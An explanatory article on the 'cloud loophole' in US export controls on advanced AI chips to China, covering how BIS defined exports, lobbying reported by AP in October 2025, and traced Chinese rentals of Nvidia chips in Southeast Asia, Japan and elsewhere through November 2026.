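# Tech lobbying and the cloud loophole in US chip export controls on China

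## Why renting a restricted chip was legal

The United States restricts the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China through export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules. It has required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and until January 2026 its default was to deny applications.

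Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips from a cloud provider and use them over the internet without anyone needing a licence. Lawmakers who objected called this the cloud loophole. Four attempts in Congress to close it had failed by October 2025, when the Associated Press reported that more than 100 tech lobbyists had disclosed working on them. BIS issued its own rule in November 2026. The loophole was never a written exemption. It came from how US law defines an export and how BIS interpreted that definition in 2009, when the computers in question were very different.

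### Chips, cloud providers and the reasons for the controls

An advanced AI chip performs many simple calculations at the same time. Developers link thousands of these chips to train an AI model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and they use similar chips to run the finished model. BIS measures a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision that took effect on 17 November 2023, set the main threshold for data-centre chips at a score of 4,800. It also covered some lower-scoring chips with high performance relative to their area.

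Cloud providers rent out the servers in their data centres. Renting out raw computing power, such as time on AI chips, is called infrastructure as a service. The customer sends a program and data over a network, and the provider's chips run the program and send back the results. Using a chip from somewhere other than where it is installed is called remote access. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need chips nearby. Tan considers rented computing more than sufficient for training the most advanced models or for intelligence analysis.

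BIS gave its reasons for the controls in the original October rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as signals intelligence and jamming, and to run the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the use of AI to track and monitor Chinese citizens. BIS added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it harder to tell which items would serve a military end. The licence requirement therefore covered the whole country, including civilian buyers.

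All of these concerns are about what people in China can compute, and by that reasoning it matters little whether the chip is in Shanghai or Malaysia. But the law BIS had to work with is largely about where things are and where they go.

### What counts as an export

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act's definitions, in the U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense* (2020), start with the "item", which can be a commodity, software or technology. Three kinds of transaction in an item then fall under control:

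- An export is the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States. The release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts.
- A re-export is the same thing between two foreign countries.
- An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within one foreign country.

The U.S. Code directs the President to control these three, and separately to control the activities of US persons (citizens, residents and companies) that relate to specific dangers such as missiles and chemical or biological weapons. BIS's regulations under the act contain a similar definition in the section *Export* (2016), which begins with "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States".

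When an engineer in Shanghai rents a chip in Virginia, the engineer's data and the results cross the border, but the chip, which is the commodity on the control list, does not. The provider also releases no technology, because the act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and the engineer receives calculations. If the chip is in Malaysia, the closest fit is an in-country transfer, which requires a new end user but no shipment. BIS did not interpret the law to mean that a data centre changes its chips' end user by handing them over to a Chinese customer, although one could argue that it does.

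The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) had settled its reading of the rules in an advisory opinion, a letter answering a company's question, on 13 January of that year. The company described customers who ran programs on pools of machines over the internet, where the provider did not see what they ran. BIS replied that providing computing capacity is a service in which the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user, and that the export regulations did not apply to that service. It added that the provider was not the exporter of any data the customer took away and had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

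Under the letter, a US person still needed a licence for any service that he or she knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the rule by ignoring likely misuse. The letter also covered computers that had gone abroad under an exception barring nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS held that this condition still applied if the owner later used the machine to provide an unregulated service. But it dropped the condition for pooled systems in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. So as early as 2009 BIS accepted that it could restrict remote use by attaching a condition to the hardware, and it had already found this difficult to do in a cloud.

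The law firm Latham & Watkins traces the later opinions in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2011 BIS decided that cloud providers did not need export licences for foreign IT staff with access to customers' controlled data. In 2014, in response to a company's question, BIS applied its 2009 reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, and agreed that the software is not exported. Under a 2016 regulation, storing properly encrypted technology on foreign servers did not count as an export, provided the servers were outside arms-embargoed countries. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly, since providers did not have to treat every customer's login as a possible export. The firm also notes that the opinions answered particular questions on particular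 facts, and that BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud.

This reading mattered little for AI chips before October 2022, because Chinese companies could generally buy the hardware until then. After that, they could still rent it because of the old opinions. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also traces the gap to BIS's interpretation of its own powers. Closing the gap would require either Congress to amend the act, as the Remote Access Security Act would do, or BIS to write a new rule.

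### Data centres abroad and data centres in the United States

A Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips from a data centre in a third country or in the United States, but BIS had different tools for each case.

For chips exported to third countries, Tan writes that BIS has the authority to limit who may use a chip remotely by putting conditions on its export licence, but that it had not historically done so. BIS can set such conditions only if the export requires a licence. Under the 2023 revision, the licence requirement based on a chip's destination covered countries in three groups that the United States lists for national-security concerns, missile concerns or an arms embargo. Malaysia is in none of these groups, so a Malaysian-owned data centre could import advanced chips without a licence. BIS would have had to extend the licence requirement to Malaysia before it could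 set any conditions.

A chip sold to a company operating in the United States is not exported, so the sale falls outside BIS's export powers, as Tan explains, even when the company is the subsidiary of a foreign parent. BIS still had power over US persons. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* that this power was the only legal basis for controlling cloud services to any user in China. CSET says BIS "arguably" had the statutory authority to expand its controls on US persons to cover such services, but had not used it.

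The word "arguably" is fair. The act ties this power to a list of specific dangers, and most rented computing has no obvious connection to missiles or nerve agents. But in October 2022 BIS had used the same power to require licences when US persons support advanced chip-making in China, even where they cannot determine the precise end use, arguing that such chips are necessary for military programmes. BIS could have made a similar argument about AI training. A rule on that basis would have covered American providers wherever their servers were, but not a foreign provider with no US persons involved in the sale.

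Most of the evidence that Chinese companies rent restricted chips concerns chips in third countries. Tan thinks they probably rent chips inside the United States too, but suggests that they prefer to avoid it because the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders.

### Executive measures from 2023 to 2026

The government acted on parts of the problem, beginning with Chinese-owned data centres abroad. The original 2022 controls depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could have its foreign subsidiary buy the chips. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence for any destination if it knew that the chips were for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS said it wanted to stop such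 companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their AI models. It would review licence applications under a presumption of denial.

This requirement stayed in force, but it applied to the buyer of the chips, and a Chinese customer renting computing power in somebody else's data centre was not a buyer. In the same document, BIS asked the public what further rules might be needed for customers who develop large AI models on rented infrastructure, and how a provider could recognise such a customer. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* did not recommend controls on US companies renting computing power to Chinese entities. One reason it gave was that the new headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese providers running their own data centres abroad.

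In January 2024 the Commerce Department published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which proposed that US providers of infrastructure as a service verify the identity of their foreign customers through know-your-customer checks like those banks carry out. The proposal was based on a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity rather than on the export control act, and it would not have required a licence for a rental. The law firm Steptoe told clients in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* that the proposal imposed no immediate obligations and that comments were due by 29 April 2024. In May 2026 Tan was still describing know-your-customer duties as something that future cloud controls would have to introduce, which suggests that the proposal had not become a working requirement.

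In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It was an interim final rule, a type that takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS created a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips and added controls on the weights (the trained internal numbers) of certain closed AI models. The licence requirement would have let BIS attach terms to chip exports to places like Malaysia, where it previously had no licence to attach them to. Tan credits the rule with some limited steps towards restricting cloud access.

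The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS announced that it would formally rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime, and would issue a replacement "in the future". On the same day, BIS warned companies about letting US chips train Chinese AI models. A foreign company that trained a model for a party headquartered in China could be put on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The law firm Baker McKenzie adds that providing access for such training could itself require a licence under existing "catch-all" rules, which apply to dangerous end uses. Renting was therefore never legal for every purpose, but the legal position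 had not changed for ordinary commercial training, which is most of what a provider would see or be told about.

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on direct sales to China. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sets out the terms. From 15 January BIS would consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The ceiling is more than four times the score at which the controls begin, and it takes in Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. In return the exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

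- the chip was already on sale in the United States, and the order would not delay any US customer's;
- shipments to China and Macau would not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- an independent US laboratory would test the chips before each shipment;
- the Chinese recipient would vet its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.

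If the recipient planned to rent the chips out, the exporter also had to name the intended remote users in countries of concern. Morgan Lewis called this a significant departure from BIS's longstanding policy on cloud access and wondered whether it "portends a reconsideration". As in 2009, the requirement was a condition attached to the hardware. It applied only to chips going to China under the new policy, not to chips in data centres elsewhere, such as Malaysia or Virginia.

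The last measure before November 2026 clarified a requirement dating from 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations, as part of its worldwide licence system. When BIS stopped enforcing the new system, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied, and the law firm Crowell & Moring describes a year of uncertainty in the trade. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement was still in force and that exporters needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) links the guidance to a general uncertainty about which chip rules were in force. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance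 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered computers and other products containing the chips.

The guidance also shows that the abandoned rule was still on the books. A year after promising to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS cited the section to which that rule had moved the requirement. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the guidance came just after the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that BIS never completed the notice to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required. None of this affected renting, and BIS even told "bona fide operators" of data centres, a term it did not define, that until further notice they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

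### One company, one server

As an example, the table shows the combined effect on a Chinese company that wanted one server full of advanced AI chips just before the November 2026 rule.

| What the company does | Licence needed? | How BIS would treat an application |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the server and has it shipped to China | Yes, since October 2022 | Case by case for chips up to roughly the H200's level, if the exporter meets the conditions; presumption of denial for anything stronger |
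| Has its Malaysian subsidiary buy the server | Yes, since November 2023 | Presumption of denial, including for the H200 |
| Rents the server from a Malaysian-owned data centre | No, unless the provider knows of a prohibited end use such as weapons work | Normally no application to make |

Under the first two rows, an H200 had a better chance of approval after January 2026 if it was going to China itself than if it was going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a nearby country. Morgan Lewis confirms that this was deliberate and gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent, which would still face denial. BIS wanted to prevent companies from using intermediary countries to get around the controls.

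The third row had no performance ceiling, so a Chinese company could rent chips that BIS would not have let it buy in any country. The subsidiary in the second row could rent them too. Legality depended on who owned the server, but in practice there could be little difference between renting and buying. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. A data centre that buys servers to fill such a contract is in effect acquiring them for one Chinese user for most of their working life, though under BIS's reading it was still selling a service.

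## What the Associated Press reported in October 2025

On 29 October 2025, the day before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, the Associated Press (AP) published *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat*, an investigation by Garance Burke, Dake Kang and Byron Tau (2025) into American technology sales to China. The story opens with the cloud loophole but is mostly about police surveillance. Its main finding was that five administrations, Republican and Democratic, had repeatedly let American companies supply technology to China's police, state agencies and surveillance industry, and had at times assisted with the sales. Some websites reprinted the story under a wrong date, but a University of Michigan (2025) listing of AP's own page confirms the October date.

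The reporters worked from Washington, San Francisco and Beijing. They drew on dozens of public-records requests, hundreds of pages of congressional testimony, lobbying disclosures, and dozens of interviews with Chinese and American executives, politicians and former US officials.

The story followed a larger one from seven weeks earlier, Kang's *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (2025). AP explained its methods for that investigation in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*. Its reporters spoke to more than 100 sources and obtained over 20,000 internal emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, along with classified papers from a Chinese military contractor and more than 4,000 procurement bids. That note does not cover the lobbying research, and in the October story the reporters listed their types of sources in one sentence but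 did not explain how they counted lobbyists or chose the relevant filings.

### What AP said about the four attempts

AP reported that lawmakers had tried and failed four times since September 2024 to close the loophole, most recently in September 2025. It also reported "a flurry of activity" by more than 100 lobbyists for tech companies and their trade associations. That number came from lobbying disclosure reports, the quarterly filings in which lobbyists report their client, the bills and issues they worked on, and their total income or spending.

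AP described the lobbying directly before the failures and joined them with the words "The result", so most readers will conclude that the lobbying caused the failures. It may have, but AP offered no document showing that it changed a vote and quoted no lawmaker who had changed position. AP also did not name the four attempts, say which companies lobbied on them, or say what the lobbyists asked for. It wrote only that they were "trying to weigh in", which could include support as well as opposition.

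A few paragraphs later, the reporters wrote in their own voice that Congress's reluctance to close this and other gaps "reflects the tremendous wealth and power of the tech industry". Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication, reprinted the story as *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China*, with the claim at the top that tech companies "have successfully lobbied against restrictions". That claim is stronger than anything AP documented about the cloud proposals.

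AP also analysed older filings and found that US tech and telecom companies and their associations had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists who listed important China-trade bills. The reporters noted that these lobbyists also listed other issues. The total therefore includes an unknown amount spent on work unrelated to China and does not measure spending on the cloud loophole.

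### The cloud examples

According to AP, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could train their AI models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or on Amazon Web Services (AWS) overseas. The gap also covered foreign-owned cloud providers. AP then gave examples of Chinese organisations and American cloud services:

| Organisation | What AP found | What the example concerns |
|---|---|---|
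| SDIC Contech, a state-owned technology company that works with AI | Procurement bids seeking "big data" analytics services from AWS and Azure | Data analysis; AP mentioned no AI chips |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a government-backed institute that researches encryption and other sensitive technologies | A request for $280,000 worth of Azure OpenAI services | AI services, meaning the use of OpenAI's finished models |
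| Dahua, a surveillance company under US sanctions | Marketing material about using AWS to offer networked surveillance outside China | Ordinary video surveillance and storage |
| Hikvision, a surveillance company under US sanctions | Similar marketing material, plus a post about a video platform, HikCentral, that can run on Azure | Ordinary video surveillance and storage |

None of these examples shows a Chinese company renting restricted chips to train a model, which was the main worry behind the proposals in Congress. The Qi Zhi Institute example comes closest, because OpenAI's models run on advanced chips that a customer in China would be using indirectly. But the customer sends questions and gets answers back, and could not use the service to build a comparable model from scratch.

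The first two examples are also only procurement bids. They are evidence that the organisations wanted to buy the service, but AP did not report that either one received it.

The US government sanctioned Dahua and Hikvision in 2019 over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the region in China's far west where most Uyghurs live. AP reported that both companies could still use American cloud services to sell surveillance to customers in other countries. Storing and streaming camera footage does not normally require the most advanced AI chips, so a rule on remote access to those chips might not affect this business. It might not affect the storage for surveillance footage that, according to AP, Microsoft and AWS both advertised to Chinese customers, either.

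### What the companies replied

Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision or working with it to provide services to others. The denial does not necessarily contradict what AP found. Hikvision wrote in its post that HikCentral can run on Azure, and a private company abroad could perhaps install it on its own Azure account without any agreement between Microsoft and Hikvision.

OpenAI told AP that it did not support access to its services from China, and that Microsoft's policies applied to the OpenAI models available through Azure. It had given much the same answer about earlier Chinese tenders, in a report carried by the US-funded broadcaster VOA. OpenAI's ban therefore did not determine whether a Chinese institute could use its models through Azure. AWS did not respond on the record to AP's questions about the cloud loophole.

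Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, argued that banning American computing from commercial markets "only benefits foreign competition" and undercuts Trump's efforts to create jobs and reduce the trade deficit. This argument concerns sales, and AP reported no comment from Nvidia on renting. Nvidia has also said that it does not make surveillance systems or work with police in China, and that it did not design its H20 chip, a model for the Chinese market, for police surveillance.

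Intel said that it follows export control policies. AMD, the White House, and the Commerce and State departments did not respond.

### The longer story about surveillance

AP did not list the five administrations, but its examples run from George W. Bush to Trump's second term. The evidence that the government actively helped is strongest for the Bush and Obama years. Archived web pages show that the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, spent more than a decade introducing American vendors to Chinese security agencies and officials. In 2004 it invited American companies to show their products at a Chinese security exposition. In 2007 the department hosted a $35 webinar on how to enter the Chinese security market. In 2010 the Commercial Service advertised opportunities to sell city-wide surveillance and alarm systems directly to China's central government.

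The State Department was also involved. In 2010 Jon Huntsman, then the US ambassador, led a business mission to Xinjiang, where the authorities had arrested thousands of Uyghurs after deadly unrest the year before. AP also obtained a 2015 State Department draft that proposed joint research with China and companies such as IBM on "smart cities", including crime and urban security.

AP's evidence about later administrations is mostly that they left sales legal. The first Trump administration sanctioned some Chinese officials and surveillance firms in 2019 and 2020, and references to working with Chinese police disappeared from the Commerce Department's annual reports for industry, but sales of surveillance equipment continued at a slower pace. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain advanced chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. He also announced that the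 government had taken a 10% stake in Intel. AP saw these deals as giving taxpayers a direct interest in the industry's profits from China, though neither was a sale to the police.

Much of this trade was legal because of another loophole, more than thirty years older than the one for AI chips. After the Chinese government killed hundreds and possibly thousands of people during the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the United States restricted exports of "crime control and detection" equipment to China. The restrictions mostly covered simple goods such as restraints, helmets, shields and batons. AP found that US regulators had warned sex shops not to ship novelty gold handcuffs to China, while broadly permitting Silicon Valley companies to sell routers, servers and software to Chinese police. Fingerprint recognition systems needed a licence, but companies could still sell equipment to process, store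 and compare fingerprints.

AP counted failed bills to close this gap in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013. The years match those of the Global Online Freedom Act, which Chris Smith, a Republican representative from New Jersey, introduced repeatedly. ProPublica's *Global Online Freedom Act of 2006* lists cosponsors from both parties and a subcommittee's approval that June. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs recommended passing the 2007 version, which reached the House calendar in February 2008, the last action that ProPublica records. The early versions dealt largely with how internet companies should handle users' data and censorship demands, and they differed on exports. The 2006 bill authorised export controls, according to the bill-tracking site LegiList, but the 2007 and 2009 texts only ordered a study of whether such controls were feasible. The December 2011 version would have controlled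 exports of telecommunications equipment. The 2013 bill, in LegiList's summary, would have made the Commerce Department list technology that helps foreign governments censor or spy, and ban its export to government users. AP reported that trade associations and dozens of companies stepped up their lobbying against Smith's proposal, arguing that the computers and routers they sold in China were the same as those they sold elsewhere. In Nextgov's *Congress' Plan to Stop Exporting Technology to Repressive Regimes* (2013), analysts warned that the way the export controls were drafted could catch innocent companies by accident.

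### Why the restrictions failed, according to four people involved

Smith told AP that the United States had been "naive or complicit in the extreme". He blamed money, including donations from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign funds. He said that when companies give large sums to members of important congressional committees, those members find it easier to listen to the industry's account. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, similarly said that the companies had "a big wallet" in common and that this, as much as anything, explained the lack of progress.

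Both men know Congress well, but both were also campaigning for tighter controls. Smith's own bills had failed. Wyden and the Republican senator Dave McCormick introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on rented chips, according to ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). In the remarks AP quoted, neither man specifically mentioned the four attempts to close the cloud loophole, and AP quoted no lawmaker who had opposed those attempts.

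Two former officials stressed that a workable rule was hard to write. Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export controls as an assistant secretary of commerce, began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in early 2016. He struggled because mass surveillance can rely on everyday cameras and software, and he thought 99% of their uses were "perfectly benign". He said that banning every camera that can recognise a face would "blow up international trade". Wolf recalled colleagues telling him the draft was too complicated, and it got no further.

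Eric Hirschhorn, whom Obama put in charge of the office that administers export controls, told AP that export controls alone were an inefficient way to defend human rights. He asked whether the United States should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 might store data about a dissident.

Wolf now advises companies on compliance, and Hirschhorn represented a trade group that lobbied for tech exporters before Obama appointed him. AP presented Hirschhorn's appointment as an example of Washington's "revolving door" between industry and government. Still, Wolf and Hirschhorn's explanation fits some of AP's evidence. By Wolf's account, his draft failed inside the government. In 2008, the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling biometric devices and security systems, but ran out of time before the next administration took office.

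In 2024 the Biden administration proposed restricting exports of facial recognition systems and blocking US goods from reaching many more military, police and intelligence users. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that this would slow business considerably and lose customers who posed no security or human rights concern, and the proposal stalled.

Wolf's difficulty applies only partly to rented chips. BIS can identify an advanced AI chip by its performance score, but it has no comparable test for a camera that police might misuse. But a cloud provider is in much the same position as a camera seller, because most of its customers' work is harmless and it may not be able to see what they are running.

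### Awards and later events

Members of Congress had responded to AP's reporting before the October story. According to an AP follow-up in Newsday, Republican Senator Josh Hawley said after the September investigation that he expected Congress would eventually have to subpoena tech companies. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called for stronger export laws.

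In May 2026 the series won the Pulitzer Prize for international reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes' citation (2026) named Kang, Burke, Tau, their AP colleague Aniruddha Ghosal and the freelance journalist Yael Grauer. The board praised an investigation into "state-of-the-art tools of mass surveillance" and did not mention lobbying or the cloud. But the Associated Press, in its report on the prize, counted the story about successive administrations letting companies and China get around chip restrictions as part of the project. The Overseas Press Club of America also gave the series its award for international business reporting.

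The surveillance rules that AP had described as stalled were still unfinished ten months after the story. On 25 August 2026 Wyden, the Republican senator John Cornyn and four other members of Congress wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to complete them. They said in the letter, published by Sen. Wyden's office (2026), that US companies could still legally export facial recognition systems to intelligence and security agencies in countries of concern for domestic surveillance. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026) connected the letter to growing pressure from both parties for a tougher line on China before a visit by Xi in September. The lawmakers did not mention AP's investigation. They wanted the final rule to go further than the 2024 draft by covering systems that recognise people by their walk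 or heartbeat.

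## How much computing power Chinese companies rent

No government agency or cloud provider has published how much restricted computing power Chinese companies rent. Two outside estimates suggest it is roughly equal to that of 700,000 to one million H100s, a restricted Nvidia chip from 2022. If so, rented chips could make up about a third of the AI computing power that Chinese companies can use. Journalists have traced only a few of the deals behind that total, and some of those involve both legal renting and alleged smuggling. Most of the traced deals involve Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100, which includes the B200, the B300 and the larger GB200 and GB300 systems.

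### A rental step by step

The clearest example is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. The Wall Street Journal traced its chips in November 2025, and PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware retell what the newspaper found:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley.
2. Aivres sold 32 server racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million.
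3. Indosat, which had secured INF Tech as a customer before it bought the racks, rented their computing power to INF Tech.
4. INF Tech trains its models on the racks over the internet.

The chips stayed in Indonesia, although PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China". Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers consider the arrangement legal, and these accounts contain no allegation of smuggling.

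Aivres is more controversial because Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged military supercomputing work, owns a third of its parent company. Aivres itself was not on the blacklist. According to a New York Times investigation described in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026), Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, and Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers. At the price Indosat paid, $3 billion would buy nearly 70,000 Blackwell chips, about thirty times as many as INF Tech rented. Aivres's absence from the blacklist is a separate issue from the cloud loophole, since another server maker could have supplied the same data centres.

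### Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba

Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, reportedly rents chips through a Japanese company called Datasection. According to MEXC, Datasection agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200 chips for $272 million for a site in Osaka, backed by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million. It then signed another three-year contract, worth $800 million, for a data centre in Sydney, where the first 10,000 chips were B300s costing $521 million. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for 15,000 B200s, but December is when the story came out, and the chips included B300s.

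The two contracts add up to the $1.2 billion. They are worth about one and a half times the price of the 15,000 chips, so the customer's commitment could pay for the hardware well within three years. Tencent may not be using all of the chips, though. The Financial Times, quoted by Wccftech, wrote that the customer would use "a significant portion" of them.

Tencent does not appear to deal with Datasection directly. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that almost all of Datasection's AI revenue, 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, comes through a Tokyo intermediary called NauNau Japan. Citing confidentiality, Datasection describes the final customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Asked about Tencent, its chief executive said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", Asianet Newsable reports. The identification of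 Tencent as the customer therefore rests on anonymous sources who spoke to Barron's and the Financial Times. Nvidia defended such arrangements in a statement carried by Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, saying the export rules allow them "by design". The dispute is about whether this kind of rental should be legal, and the reports do not accuse Datasection of smuggling.

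The Financial Times also reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to Techzine, offshore training has increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the weaker H20 chip. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) describes servers running on H20s, whereas the later reporting on Aivres concerns Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware explains that the companies leased from foreign-owned data centres, which was legal. These reports do not give the number of chips.

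There is less evidence about state-linked organisations. Tan counts at least eleven that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. The count is based on procurement records, which, like the bids AP found, do not show that anyone received the service. The count also does not indicate how much computing power was involved. Seeking to rent computing power, like renting it, was not illegal.

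### Megaspeed

Legal renting and alleged smuggling are hardest to separate in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023 and has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, among other countries.

Megaspeed's known Chinese customer is Alibaba. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia and took some of their assets as security, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024, pledged its entire business to Apex, according to the Financial Times.

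The source told Reuters that such prepayments are common between data centres and their customers. Still, the arrangement is close to a purchase. Apex would have needed a licence to buy restricted chips because its parent is Chinese, but it could finance a data centre and hold a claim on the company that owned the servers.

The smuggling allegation is that chips may have gone somewhere other than Megaspeed's data centres. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected the company with Singaporean officials in June 2025, when Nvidia also put it on a "no sell" list. Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and others made false declarations when buying servers. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries and Apex to the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" that they were, or would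 become, involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users.

A risk of diversion is a lower standard than proof, and AsiaOne notes that nobody has found that Megaspeed broke the rules. China denies the allegation, and Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A reliable census could answer much of the smuggling question, because chips still in the data centres have not been smuggled into China. But it would not settle the political argument. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers, a practice that was generally legal until that month.

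### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark results came close to those of the newest American systems. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the accusation that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models.

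Kratsios presented two different accusations together as a breach of export controls. If Moonshot acquired the servers, somebody needed a licence to supply them, wherever they were. If it rented the chips in Thailand from a company that was not Chinese, the transaction was probably legal. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means training a model on the outputs of that stronger model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios offered no evidence of distillation and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates made it possible.

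More evidence about Moonshot's hardware emerged in November, when Bloomberg obtained financing documents for a deal signed in August. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot was to rent 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner was a Beijing company that describes itself as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcohol, and the documents did not show where that business got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any relationship with the owner. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

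This rental would not have relied on the cloud loophole, because the servers were inside China. Bloomberg estimated the price at roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States, which helps to explain why Chinese companies would rather rent abroad. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot had also planned to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but dropped the deal after the US announced its new rule in November.

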